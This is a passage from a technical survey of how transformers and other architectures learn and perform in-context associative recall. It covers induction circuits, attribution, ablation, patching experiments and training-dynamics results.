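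In the two-layer circuit, the weights allow separate tests of matching and retrieval. Multiplying the matrices along the route from the previous-token head to the induction head's keys gives a table with a row and a column for every token:

$$W_E^\top\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, W_E ,$$

where (1) marks the previous-token head and (2) the induction head. The entry for "fig" and "fig" is the score that a final "fig" gives to a position just after an earlier "fig", assuming that the first head attends entirely to the previous token. If the circuit matches every cue, the diagonal entry is the largest in each row. The corresponding table for retrieval is $W_U W_{OV}^{(2)} W_E$, which should also have a large diagonal if the head copies what it attends to.

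Unlike attention scores, the tables include cues that no test sequence contained. But they show what the heads could do along one route, which the model may not rely on. For example, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four language models that had to judge whether statements were true. The team used the weights alone to find neurons and other components that promote or suppress words like "true" and "false". In each model, one or two of these carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Some of the others had no effect, and some pushed against the correct verdict.

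#### Splitting a score into pairs of features

In a large language model, the residual stream contains much more than the identity of one or two tokens, so a table over the vocabulary leaves out most of what determines a score. Kamath and colleagues use features from a sparse autoencoder instead. Their method, QK attribution, writes the residual stream at each position as a sum of active features, plus a bias and a remainder that the autoencoder fails to capture. The attention score then splits into one term for each pair of features:

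$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; v_a^\top W_{QK}\, v_b \;+\; \text{terms with the bias and the remainder},$$

where $f_a(i)$ is the activity of feature $a$ at position $i$ and $v_a$ is its direction.

In the fig circuit, the features at the final position are "current token is fig" and "previous token is 3". At the position of the 7, they are "current token is 7" and "previous token is fig". Of the four pairs, only "current token is fig" with "previous token is fig" has a nonzero term, so it accounts for the whole score of 5.

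Attention scores in real models combine several matches between query and key. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". One large term in the attention score paired "Mary" on the query side with "token after Mary" on the key side, as in ordinary induction. Another paired a feature for the names of aunts and uncles on the query side with the same feature on the key side. The two matches contributed independently, since pairing the query feature from one with the key feature from the other had little effect.

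Luger and colleagues applied the method to the "gleam" head and decomposed its OV circuit in a similar way. The main term in the score paired an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then promoted the same token it attended to, another line break. It therefore matches approximately but copies exactly, a distinction that the attention pattern alone could not establish.

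These terms leave out the competition between positions, so a large term may not affect where the head attends. Suppose one pair of features adds the same large amount to the score of every number in the context. That pair will rank high on the list for the 7 but doesn't favour the 7 over the 3. The heads in the Aunt examples had a term like this, a general preference for names, which helps explain why they attended to a name but not why they attended to that one in particular. Subtracting the terms for the strongest competitor would remove anything the two positions have in common.

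A list of terms for one prompt also doesn't necessarily apply to other prompts. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens of a year. Attributions on single examples were consistent with the head handling every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the team tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

### Ablation and backup heads

Ablation tests whether a model needs a component. The researcher replaces the component's output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its output on another input, and measures how much worse the model does.

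Ablating a whole induction head disables matching and retrieval at once, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of them the model needed. A narrower ablation only makes the head's attention weights equal, so the head still passes on tokens but no longer selects among them. In the fig sequence, with its start marker, the 7 and the 3 would each get a weight of 1/6, so the head would not favor either one.

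The replacement value matters more than it may seem. Ahmad and colleagues place every ablation on a scale defined by two contrasting prompts. If $m$ is the midpoint between a component's activations on the two prompts and $\Delta$ is its activation on the other prompt minus that on the current one, setting the activation to $v$ corresponds to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 changes nothing, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and a dose of −1 gives the component its activation from the other prompt. If the activation is 3 on the current prompt and 1 on the other, these doses set it to 3, 2 and 1. Setting the activation to zero is then a dose of −2, which pushes the component well past its value on the other prompt instead of just removing the difference.

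#### When other heads make up for the loss

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of backup heads in GPT-2 small. On the indirect-object task, three heads help write the correct name to the output. The correct name's logit normally leads the other name's by 2.57, and removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads together with the eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

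To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each remaining head, both in the intact model and after removing the three main heads. They rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When the team instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was about 40 percent, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

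Researchers disagree about what the compensating components do in the intact model. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as inactive until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating components always oppose the signal, and that ablation only removes this opposition. If a component switches on only after the main heads fail, its response to increasingly strong partial ablations should stay flat and then rise. If it was already opposing the signal, its response should be proportional to the strength of the ablation.

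Ahmad and colleagues found that responses to the dose were mostly linear. In the true-or-false task, 68 of the 81 components they tested responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted most of the variation at doses in between. In the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. These results make the counterweight account plausible for many components, although the other three indirect-object heads did not fit it.

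There may be more than one kind of compensation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, and measured 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from heads and feed-forward layers other than the heads that suppress copying. But the 0.51 is a net change across many components, so it doesn't show how many were inactive before the removal and how many had been counteracting the retrieval heads.

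A large drop in performance on a recall task after removing an attention head is good evidence that the model uses that head, but the head could be either matching the query to the key or retrieving the value.

### Patching keys, then values

Patching can separate the two. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and puts selected vectors from one run into the other. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text, defines the two patches needed here for a single head:

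- A key patch recomputes the head's attention scores using key vectors from the other prompt. The value vectors stay as they were.
- A value patch keeps the head's attention weights and replaces the value vectors.

Take "fig 7 plum 3 fig" as the prompt to be changed and "plum 8 fig 5 fig" as the source of the new vectors. The right answers are 7 and 5. In the two-layer circuit, the induction head's key vectors contain the previous token and its value vectors contain the current one:

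| Position | Key in the original | Key in the source | Value in the original | Value in the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | fig | plum | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | plum | fig | 3 | 5 |

The first test patches the key vectors at all positions. The query vector still comes from "fig", but the matching key moves from position 2 to position 4. The value at position 4 is still the original 3, so the model should output 3. The patch changes which pair the head selects without changing the contents of the pairs.

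We then restore the keys and patch the value vectors. The head still attends to position 2, but the value vector there now encodes an 8. The model should therefore output 8, which does not occur in the original prompt.

| Vectors patched | Position selected | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 7 |
| keys | 4 | 3 |
| values | 2 | 8 |
| keys and values | 4 | 5 |

With this pair of prompts, each condition has a different answer. If the source were "plum 7 fig 3 fig", the value patch would change nothing, because both prompts have the same numbers in the same places. If it were "fig 3 plum 7 fig", the value patch would produce 3, which the model could also produce by selecting the other pair.

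Patching the whole residual stream at positions 2 and 4 replaces keys and values together and gives 5, so it can't separate matching from retrieval. Patching only the first head's output at those positions changes what the keys contain and gives 3. Patching the query vector requires a source with a different final token. If the source ends in "plum", this patch should make the head select the plum pair and output 3.

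A patch may change a model's output just because it disrupts the computation, so a good measure compares the predicted answer with the alternatives. *The Key Handoff* (2026), for example, takes the increase in the predicted answer's score and subtracts the average increase for the other answers in the prompt. Selected heads also need to be tested on new data, because the best of many candidates will look good partly by chance. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* selected from 1,152 heads using one set of prompt pairs and tested the selected heads on another.

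In *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), patching value vectors at one position accounted for almost all of an effect of early attention, while patching queries, keys or attention weights did almost nothing. These negative results help show that the effect depends on what information the heads carry, not on where they attend.

#### Patches that create unnatural states

Suppose the researcher patches only the key at position 4. The keys at positions 2 and 4 now both match "fig", so the head splits its attention evenly between the 7 and the 3, as if the prompt contained two fig pairs. If no training prompt repeated a cue, the model has never been in this state, and its output may reveal little about how it normally works.

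Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. If a network's natural vectors fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though each coordinate comes from a natural vector. They measured similar departures for three common methods in language models.

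Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation. They call it pernicious if it activates a pathway the model doesn't use on natural inputs, because the patch may then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt, so the team knew which successful interventions depended on them. Measuring the distance from a patched vector to the nearest natural vector did not help identify these interventions. On a task with gendered pronouns, the patched vectors that succeeded through hidden pathways tended to be closer to natural vectors than the other successful ones.

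In a better check, Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping later neurons' activations within their range on natural prompts with the same output, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. The check worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of that range, but was unreliable when only the combination of activations was unusual.

The risk was greatest for interventions trained to produce the desired answer. On the pronoun task, when the hidden pathways were visible in single neurons, 81 to 100 percent of one such method's successes relied mainly on them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range, compared with about 30 percent for one restricted, trained method in Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task. Hidden pathways are therefore less of a concern for a simple patch between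 two natural prompts than for one found by an optimiser, but checking individual neurons can't rule out unusual combinations of them in either case.

### Where different architectures join the pair

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, used patching to compare seven architectures on associative recall. (The first author, Aryaman Arora, is not the Arora who introduced MQAR.) Each sequence had 32 pairs and one query. Cues and answers came from separate vocabularies, with 8,192 tokens in total. They trained two-layer networks of five widths, from 16 to 256, on about 100,000 sequences.

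Unlike the standard transformer, the other architectures don't compare every token with every other. Mamba updates a fixed-size memory in a way that depends on the input. DeltaNet uses a form of linear attention. Based alternates linear attention with short convolutions, which combine each token with the few before it using fixed weights. BaseConv uses only convolutions. H3 and Hyena are the attention-free designs that also struggled with Gaussian Match-and-Copy.

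The experiment replaces the queried cue in the list with another token, so the network can no longer find the pair. It then restores the original vector at a single position, at the input to the second layer, and checks whether the right answer recovers:

- If restoring the answer's position helps, the first layer had already copied the cue there, as in the induction circuit.
- If restoring the query token helps, the first layer had already completed the whole lookup.
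- If restoring the cue's position helps, the second layer does the whole lookup.

At width 256, the average probability of the right answer was, in percent:

| Architecture | Intact | Cue replaced | Restored at cue | Restored at answer | Restored at query token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
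| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The transformer and Based use the first layer to join the cue and the answer at the answer's position, and the second layer to look up the pair. Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena finish the lookup in the first layer. BaseConv does almost as well without the right cue as with it, so its score of 8.5 percent reflects little or no recall.

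Results from single-layer models are consistent with this. One-layer transformers and one-layer Based networks failed, whereas a one-layer Mamba reached 96.25 percent accuracy, compared with 91.25 percent for a two-layer Mamba. Without positional information, the transformer's accuracy fell from 100 to 5.62 percent, as one would expect if its first layer finds the previous token by position.

#### A second look inside Mamba

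Restoring a whole layer's input can't show what happens within the layer. Arora, Rathi and colleagues looked within Mamba's layers by varying the length of their short convolution, which normally spans four tokens. Mamba failed to learn the task with no convolution or a span of one token, but learned it with a span of two. It therefore needs access to the previous token, as the transformer does.

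The team then replaced the cue again and restored the convolution's output at different positions. In nine of the ten Mamba networks that had learned the task to some degree, information about the cue had moved to the next cue in the list. In "fig 7 plum 3", for example, both "fig" and "7" would be available at "plum". In the remaining network, the information moved to the answer's position, but in the second layer.

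Arora, Rathi and colleagues conclude that Mamba also performs induction, with both steps inside one layer. This conclusion depends on using "induction" for any process that first joins a pair and then retrieves from it. The more concrete finding is that a test that examined only the answer's position would have missed where Mamba joins the pair.

Accuracy alone can't support such distinctions. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained three architectures on lists of 16 pairs. The transformer scored 100 percent, Mamba 97.8 and the LSTM 0.5. They interpret Mamba's slower training and imperfect score as a sign that it only approximates retrieval by content, but a complete lookup mechanism that sometimes fails would explain the score equally well. The LSTM's score is easier to interpret. Picking at random from the 16 answers in the context would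 give about 6 percent, so the LSTM had not even narrowed its choice to those answers.

#### Associative Treecall

In ordinary recall tasks, the answer always comes right after the cue. Arora, Rathi and colleagues designed Associative Treecall to remove this regularity. A random grammar generates a string in which each token except the root has a parent, much as words in a sentence depend on one another. The network then receives a token from the string and must output a related one. The distance between the two varies, so attending to the previous token isn't enough to link them.

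Most architectures solved the new task the same way as the old one. The transformer, Based and BaseConv mainly joined the pair at the answer's position, and the others mostly completed the lookup in a single layer. Mamba now matched or beat every other architecture at each width. Without its short convolution, it still reached 93.4 percent at width 256, ahead of Based at 92.2 and BaseConv at 89.7. Restoring the answer's position now recovered most of its performance, so this version had split the lookup across two layers, as a transformer does. The same architecture can so use different mechanisms depending on the task and which parts it has.

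Treecall scores are harder to interpret, because the grammar makes some pairings more likely than others and the networks scored well above zero even with the wrong cue. In another experiment, the team withheld 20 percent of the possible query-answer combinations from training. A transformer of width 256 scored 95.62 percent on combinations seen in training and 68.12 percent on new ones. Transformers and Mamba both generalised to some extent despite their different mechanisms, so joining the pair in a separate layer did not guarantee better generalisation.

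All these interventions test matching more directly than retrieval. Replacing a cue leaves the answer in the sequence and breaks only its link to the cue. Retrieval could be tested in the same way by replacing the answer and restoring its original vector at different points.

### Measuring copying and lookup with 4,096 pairs

In a standard transformer, each attention head spreads weight over many positions, which makes it hard to count how often matching or retrieval succeeds. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) avoids this problem with a different attention rule, LEMA, which turns every number in the query and key vectors into +1 or −1. Each position then attends only to the most recent earlier position whose key is identical to its query. If no key matches, the head outputs zero.

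The models have two layers with one head each. Each sequence lists up to 4,096 cue-answer pairs, then repeats all the cues in random order without their answers. Brösamle trained three LEMA models on lists of 8 pairs, and all three scored above 99.5 percent on lists of 4,096.

The models use the induction circuit, but with an unusual first step. In the first layer, all cues have the same key. Almost every answer has a query identical to this key, so it attends to the most recent cue, the one just before it. In the second layer, the key at each answer depends almost entirely on the cue copied there. When the cue appears again, its query matches that key.

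Brösamle measured both steps on two sequences of 4,096 pairs:

| Model | Answers that attend to their cue | Queries that attend to their answer | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.93% | 99.77% | 99.77% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 99.56% | 99.57% |
| 3 | 99.56% | 99.44% | 99.46% |

The last two columns differ by at most about two of the 8,192 queries, so the errors are almost certainly matching errors. Retrieval works nearly every time the second head finds the right position.

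The figures also suggest where matching fails. Model 2 failed to copy the cue about 4 times but failed to find the answer about 36 times. Even if every copying failure caused one failed lookup, most of its errors must have come from the second layer. In model 3, copying failed about 36 times and the lookup about 46 times, so copying failures may explain most of its errors.

The same measurements on standard transformers look very different. Brösamle had to train these on gradually longer lists, but all three then solved the task almost perfectly. Their average attention weights were:

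| Model | From each answer to its cue | From each query to its answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

A model can still answer correctly when its attention is diffuse, and here even a copying weight of about one half was enough. The model with the most concentrated copying had the least concentrated lookup. Neither score would therefore be a good way to rank these models by how well they perform the task.

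#### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An account of a mechanism is more convincing if it predicts the model's behavior on inputs unlike the training data. LEMA's rule implies that when a cue has several answers, the model should return the latest one. Brösamle tested this with 64 cues, each paired with four different answers, although no model had seen conflicting pairs in training. The LEMA models gave the latest answer an average probability of 99.6 percent. Standard transformers gave it 52.8 percent and spread the rest over the earlier answers and other tokens. Gated DeltaNet, which has a fixed-size memory, gave it 23.3 percent.

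#### A test for leaking attention

LEMA models train with stick-breaking attention, a softer rule that gradually becomes exact. A head works backwards from the query. Each position takes a fraction of the remaining attention, depending on how well its key matches, and leaves the rest for earlier positions. Small fractions add up over many positions. If every wrong position takes 1 percent of what remains, about 72 percent of the attention is left after 32 positions, but less than 1 percent after 500.

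Brösamle trained three more models on 8 pairs, and these kept the soft rule throughout. Their accuracies were 6, 98 and 94 percent with 512 pairs, and 0, 23 and 9 percent with 4,096. Accuracy alone does not show whether the drop occurred because the models could not tell so many cues apart.

Brösamle tested whether leaking attention was the cause by setting every attention fraction below 0.1 to zero during evaluation, without retraining the models. All three models then scored above 90 percent with 4,096 pairs. Their weights could already distinguish most of the cues and retrieve the answers, but the many small fractions had together taken too much attention away from the match. Raising the cutoff to 0.3 substantially reduced accuracy.

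## How matching and copying are learned

On recall tasks, the loss usually drops a little at the start of training, stays flat for a long time and then falls sharply. During the flat stretch the network often guesses among the answers in the context.

### Why learning stalls and then jumps

A head that finds the right position gains little if it can't copy what is there, and a head that can copy gains little if it attends to everything equally. Suppose full attention to position $j$ would add $o_j$ to the right answer's logit. With attention weights $A_j$, the head adds $z = \sum_j A_j o_j$. If the right answer is at position $m$, small improvements in copying and matching change $z$ at the rates

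$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial o_m} = A_m, \qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial s_m} = A_m\,(o_m - z).$$

Attention is nearly uniform before training. In a sequence of 100 tokens, $A_m$ is then about 0.01, so the training signal for copying is only a hundredth as strong as it would be with perfect attention. Matching gets almost no signal, because $o_j$ is roughly the same at every position until the head learns to copy, which leaves $o_m - z$ close to zero. As copying improves, the signal for matching grows, and sharper attention then strengthens the signal for copying. The two-layer circuit adds another dependency, since the second head can match only if the first has moved the cue to the answer's position.

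*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) was an early attempt to intervene during training to test how matching and copying are learned. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with random labels, then one of the characters again for the network to label. With 50 characters and five labels, a two-layer network's accuracy stalled at 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing between the two labels in the sequence, and then rose to 99.99 percent.

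The paper models the stall with three vectors whose product has to reach a target. A version with single numbers is enough to see the effect. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ start at 0.01, and let training minimise $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Then $a$ grows at the rate $bc\,(1-abc)$, which is tiny while $b$ and $c$ are small. Setting some of the numbers to 1 from the start removes most of the delay:

| Set to 1 from the start | Initial growth rate of $a$ | Time until $a$ reaches 0.5 |
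|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.0001 | 98 |
| $c$ | 0.01 | 4.1 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 0.99 | 0.7 |

In the last case, $a$ approaches its target smoothly, without a plateau. The researchers looked for the same pattern in the network. They replaced some of its activations with ideal ones throughout training, so that it had to learn only the remaining steps:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
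|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | long stall, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| the previous-token attention pattern | everything else | much the same |
| the whole first layer | second-layer matching and copying | a sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| copying | both steps of matching | a short stall, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| the first layer and copying | second-layer matching | nearly smooth |
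| both steps of matching | copying | smooth |

The stall therefore seems to occur because the first layer, the second-layer match and the copying step depend on one another. Increasing the number of labels made copying slower to learn but not second-layer matching, although earlier work had mostly treated copying as easy. Increasing the number of characters had the opposite effect. Two tasks can thus have equally long plateaus for different reasons, and the loss curves alone don't show which reason applies.

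The network had eight heads in its second layer, although one was enough to solve the task. When the researchers trained the network with only one of these heads active, it eventually solved the task whichever head they used, but later than the full network did. Extra heads can therefore speed up learning even if the trained network hardly needs them.

### Copying first, matching later

The two rates above suggest that copying should start before matching, because only copying has a signal under uniform attention. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, observed this order in a two-layer network. They generated strings from the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare's text, except that each string had a few trigger letters, each always followed by one letter chosen at random for that string. The network learned the ordinary letter pairs first. It then built an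 induction head, working back from the output. It learned what to output while attention was still uniform, and only afterwards learned where to attend. When the same letters were triggers in every string, the finished head responded only to those letters.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derive the order mathematically. They first trained an ordinary two-layer network with one head per layer and found that each step of the circuit appeared in the network's weights as a single diagonal line. In the first layer, for example, the line just off the main diagonal made each position attend to the one before it.

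To explain this structure, Muşat and colleagues analysed a simplified network with three matrices, one for attention in each of its two layers and one for the output. Each layer adds its result in coordinates that nothing else uses. Cues and answers are random vectors of length $D$, and each pair also has a random position vector that lets the network connect the cue to its answer. The network has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 for $D = 64$, but they prove that training can move these weights in only 19 directions, regardless of $D$ and the number of pairs.

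The proof uses symmetry. Applying the same rotation to all cue and answer vectors doesn't change the distribution of the data, so it can't change the average gradient. A block of weights that compares two such vectors can therefore only become a multiple of the identity matrix, which a single number describes. Blocks that compare positions need at most two numbers, and blocks that mix tokens with positions stay at zero. This leaves 3 numbers for the first layer, 12 for the second and 4 for the output.

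Only three of the 19 grew large in the experiments:

- $\alpha$ makes each answer attend to its cue in the first layer.
- $\beta$ makes the query attend to the answer whose copied cue matches it.
- $\gamma$ copies the attended answer to the output.

When Muşat and colleagues allowed only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to change, the circuit formed slightly sooner than before. They prove that in this reduced network $\gamma$ always passes 1/2 first, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$. With $N$ pairs, the time to reach 1/2 grows in proportion to $N$ for $\gamma$ and to $N^2$ for $\beta$ and $\alpha$.

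The second layer learns to match before the first layer has learned to supply the cue. This is possible because an untrained first layer already supplies a weak version of it. In "fig 7 plum 3 fig", uniform attention over the current and earlier tokens puts half of the 7's weight on "fig" but only a quarter of the 3's, so the query "fig" matches the 7 better than the 3. The cue gets weaker as the list gets longer, which is why $\beta$ takes so long to learn. Once $\beta$ has been learned, improving the first layer helps immediately, and $\alpha$ follows quickly.

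The theorem about 19 directions assumes that all weights start at zero, that every training step averages over all possible data, and that no direction in the vector space is special. The result on timing also assumes orthogonal vectors and a query that always concerns the last pair. Real tokens differ in frequency and meaning, so the weights learned from them may not be as regular. *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang, 2025) constructs a case with less regular weights, using a network with linear attention, perfect copying and the previous token already available at each position. When only the query-key matrix is trained, it moves towards a direction whose cosine with the textbook matching matrix is 0.58, where 1 would be full agreement.

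### How long the stall lasts

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied the length of the plateau, first in a task even simpler than recall. The network sees $T$ random vectors with $d$ coordinates and must output a fixed transformation of the last one. It has to learn the transformation and learn to attend to the last position. Let $w$ be its progress on the transformation and $\Delta$ the lead of the last position in attention score. Solving the paper's equations for the start of training gives

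$$w = \sinh(t/\tau), \qquad \Delta = \cosh(t/\tau) - 1, \qquad \tau = T\sqrt{d} .$$

At $t = \tau/10$, $w$ is 0.1 but $\Delta$ is only 0.005. Attention lags because changing it brings no benefit until the transformation has begun to form. Later, both grow exponentially until the approximation no longer holds. Since $\tau$ determines how fast they grow, doubling the sequence length roughly doubles the length of the plateau. In simulations, the plateau's length grew as $T^{0.99} d^{0.49}$, very close to the prediction.

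On associative recall, length matters much more. Zucchet and colleagues trained two-layer transformers and recorded the number of steps until accuracy reached 5 percent, which was roughly

$$0.55 \times (\text{vocabulary size})^{0.79} \times (\text{number of pairs})^{2.25} .$$

Doubling the vocabulary thus multiplies the time by about 1.7, and doubling the number of pairs multiplies it by about 4.8. The exponent for the number of pairs is close to the 2 that Muşat and colleagues prove for their simplified network. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that it is so high because two layers have to learn focused attention together. With fewer than 20 pairs, guessing among the answers in the context already scores more than 5 percent, so the measure may record when the network narrows its choice to those answers, before it can match queries to keys.

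In these networks, both attention layers appeared to learn at the same time, in a single jump. This is compatible with the fixed order in the theorem, because if $\alpha$ follows soon after $\beta$, the gap may be too short to notice in a full network.

Repetition shortens the plateau. In one experiment, the queried pair appeared several times in the context, which gives the right answer more weight while attention is still uniform. Training was up to four times as fast, even when measured on sequences without repetition. In a second experiment, two tokens were queried more often than the rest, which made training up to twice as fast. The network learns the frequent cases sooner, and the attention it develops for them helps it learn the others.

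With too much repetition in the training sequences, the networks learned a shortcut. If the queried pair appears more often than any other, a network can answer correctly by picking the most common answer, without matching the query to a key. Tests on sequences without repetition revealed this shortcut, and some of the runs trained with heavy repetition improved on those tests only late in training.

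The number of steps also depends on the training settings. In *Sparse attention 6*, a blog post from January 2026, Liu reran the recall task because the original networks had needed about 100,000 steps on long lists. With 32 pairs, 64 tokens and a learning rate of 0.01, networks with embeddings of a suitable size learned to recall in under 1,000 steps. Under the same settings, networks with embeddings that were too small or too large failed, and at one size the network learned the task and then became unstable. The power law therefore describes how difficulty grows within one training set-up, not how long a transformer inherently needs. A network that fails after a fixed number of steps may only have had an unsuitable learning rate.

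### When copying gets ahead of matching

Copying may improve so quickly that sharp attention is never needed. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, studied this in one-layer networks, using sequences from four classes. Each class had its own query token, its own next token and ten informative context tokens. Ten other tokens were common to all classes and carried no information. They trained every network until its loss was almost zero, then measured how much attention went to the informative tokens.

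The experiments compared factorised and collapsed versions of each circuit. A factorised circuit has two matrices that are trained separately, as in an ordinary transformer, while a collapsed circuit has a single matrix in place of their product. Both forms can represent the same computation in this setting, but they led to different attention patterns. Networks with a collapsed OV circuit attended mostly to informative tokens. Networks with both circuits factorised made many correct predictions while attending little to those tokens.

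The reason is that factorising a circuit changes its speed of learning. Replace the matrices with single numbers, so that $c = ab$ with $a = b$, and let $g$ be the downhill slope of the loss with respect to $c$. A collapsed circuit changes at the rate $g$. In a factorised one, $a$ changes at the rate $bg$ and $b$ at the rate $ag$, so their product changes at

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = (a^2 + b^2)\,g = 2c\,g .$$

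The factorised circuit learns slowly while $c$ is small and speeds up as $c$ grows. Vashisht and Ramaswamy prove a matrix version of this, provided the two factors start balanced.

They also trained the OV circuit alone, with a fixed share of attention on the informative tokens. When the circuit was factorised, a share of 0.2 was enough to bring the loss close to zero, and increasing the share beyond 0.4 helped little. With a collapsed OV circuit, increasing the share kept helping over a much wider range.

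A simplified case shows how much the OV circuit can make up for. Suppose there are 5 informative tokens, 50 uninformative ones and 5 classes. If $\alpha$ is now the share of attention on the informative tokens and $\mu$ the strength of the OV circuit, the right answer has the probability

$$\frac{e^{\alpha\mu}}{e^{\alpha\mu} + 4} .$$

With uniform attention, $\alpha$ is 1/11, and the network needs $\mu \approx 66$ to assign 99 percent probability to the right answer. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, it needs only $\mu \approx 6.6$. Whether attention stays near uniform or becomes focused depends on $r$, the ratio of the QK circuit's learning rate to the OV circuit's. Until attention saturates, OV strength grows like $\ln t$ and QK strength like $r(\ln t)^2$. In simulations, the loss fell to zero for every ratio, but attention was nearly perfect for $r = 100$ and still close to uniform for $r = 0.01$. Vashisht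 and Ramaswamy note in their conference slides that when the OV circuit learns faster, predictions can improve before the model attends to the relevant tokens.

Raising only the learning rate of the query and key weights had a similar effect on real text. The researchers used three datasets with annotations that mark the relevant words, and multiplied this rate by 20, 100 and 30 respectively:

| Dataset | Test score, equal rates | Test score, faster QK | Attention mostly on relevant words, equal rates | Attention mostly on relevant words, faster QK |
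|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (answering questions) | 56.1 | 56.9 | 12.7% | 43.0% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 92.4 | 93.4 | 41.7% | 76.9% |
| HateXplain (detecting hate speech) | 55.7 | 56.9 | 0.0% | 43.5% |

Attention changed far more than the scores did, so two networks that do equally well on a task can have very different attention patterns. However, the synthetic task doesn't involve in-context recall. Its informative tokens indicate the same answer in every sequence, so averaging over many positions does little harm. In a list of new pairs, every wrong position holds a competing answer. A strong OV circuit can amplify a slight attention preference for the right position, as in the earlier example with 256 positions, but it can't produce that preference.

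### Matching with random query and key weights

In Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, the query and key weights don't learn at all. One version of the network kept them at their random starting values and trained everything else. Another replaced attention with a random mixing pattern that was the same for every input. On recall lists of up to 30 pairs and on Wikipedia text, the results were:

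| Network | Recall accuracy | Loss on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 2.78 |
| Random query and key weights | 97.0% | 3.07 |
| Random mixing pattern | 11.2% | 3.73 |

The lists had 1 to 30 pairs, so picking a random answer from the context would score about 13 percent. The network with the fixed mixing pattern therefore shows no sign of matching, but the network with random query and key weights formed an induction circuit.

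A random comparison can work because the network can still learn what to compare. In the two-layer circuit, matching depends on the table $W_E^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} W_E$, which should have its largest entries on the diagonal. Dong and colleagues froze only $W_{QK}$, so training could still change the embeddings $W_E$ and the first head's output $W_{OV}^{(1)}$ until the copied cue and the query matched under the random comparison. The query and key weights therefore need not be learned, but the vectors they act on must be, and the attention scores must depend on the input. Karbevski and Mijoski's models, which have no learned query weights, also support this conclusion.

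As the lists grew longer, accuracy fell sooner with random query and key weights than in the standard network. Dong and colleagues also prove that one layer with random query and key weights, together with a feed-forward network, can approximate any continuous function of a bounded input in which each output depends only on the current and earlier tokens. The theorem doesn't limit the layer's size, so it doesn't contradict the results on small one-layer transformers. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights.

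Changes in $W_Q$ and $W_K$ therefore do not reliably show how matching develops, because these matrices can stay unchanged while the network improves from chance to near-perfect recall.

### Losing the ability to recall

In-context recall can also disappear later in training. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues described at the beginning, each character kept its label throughout training. The network at first used the pairing in the context to choose the label, but later used a fixed skip-trigram. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, as the network gradually shifted toward the skip-trigram.

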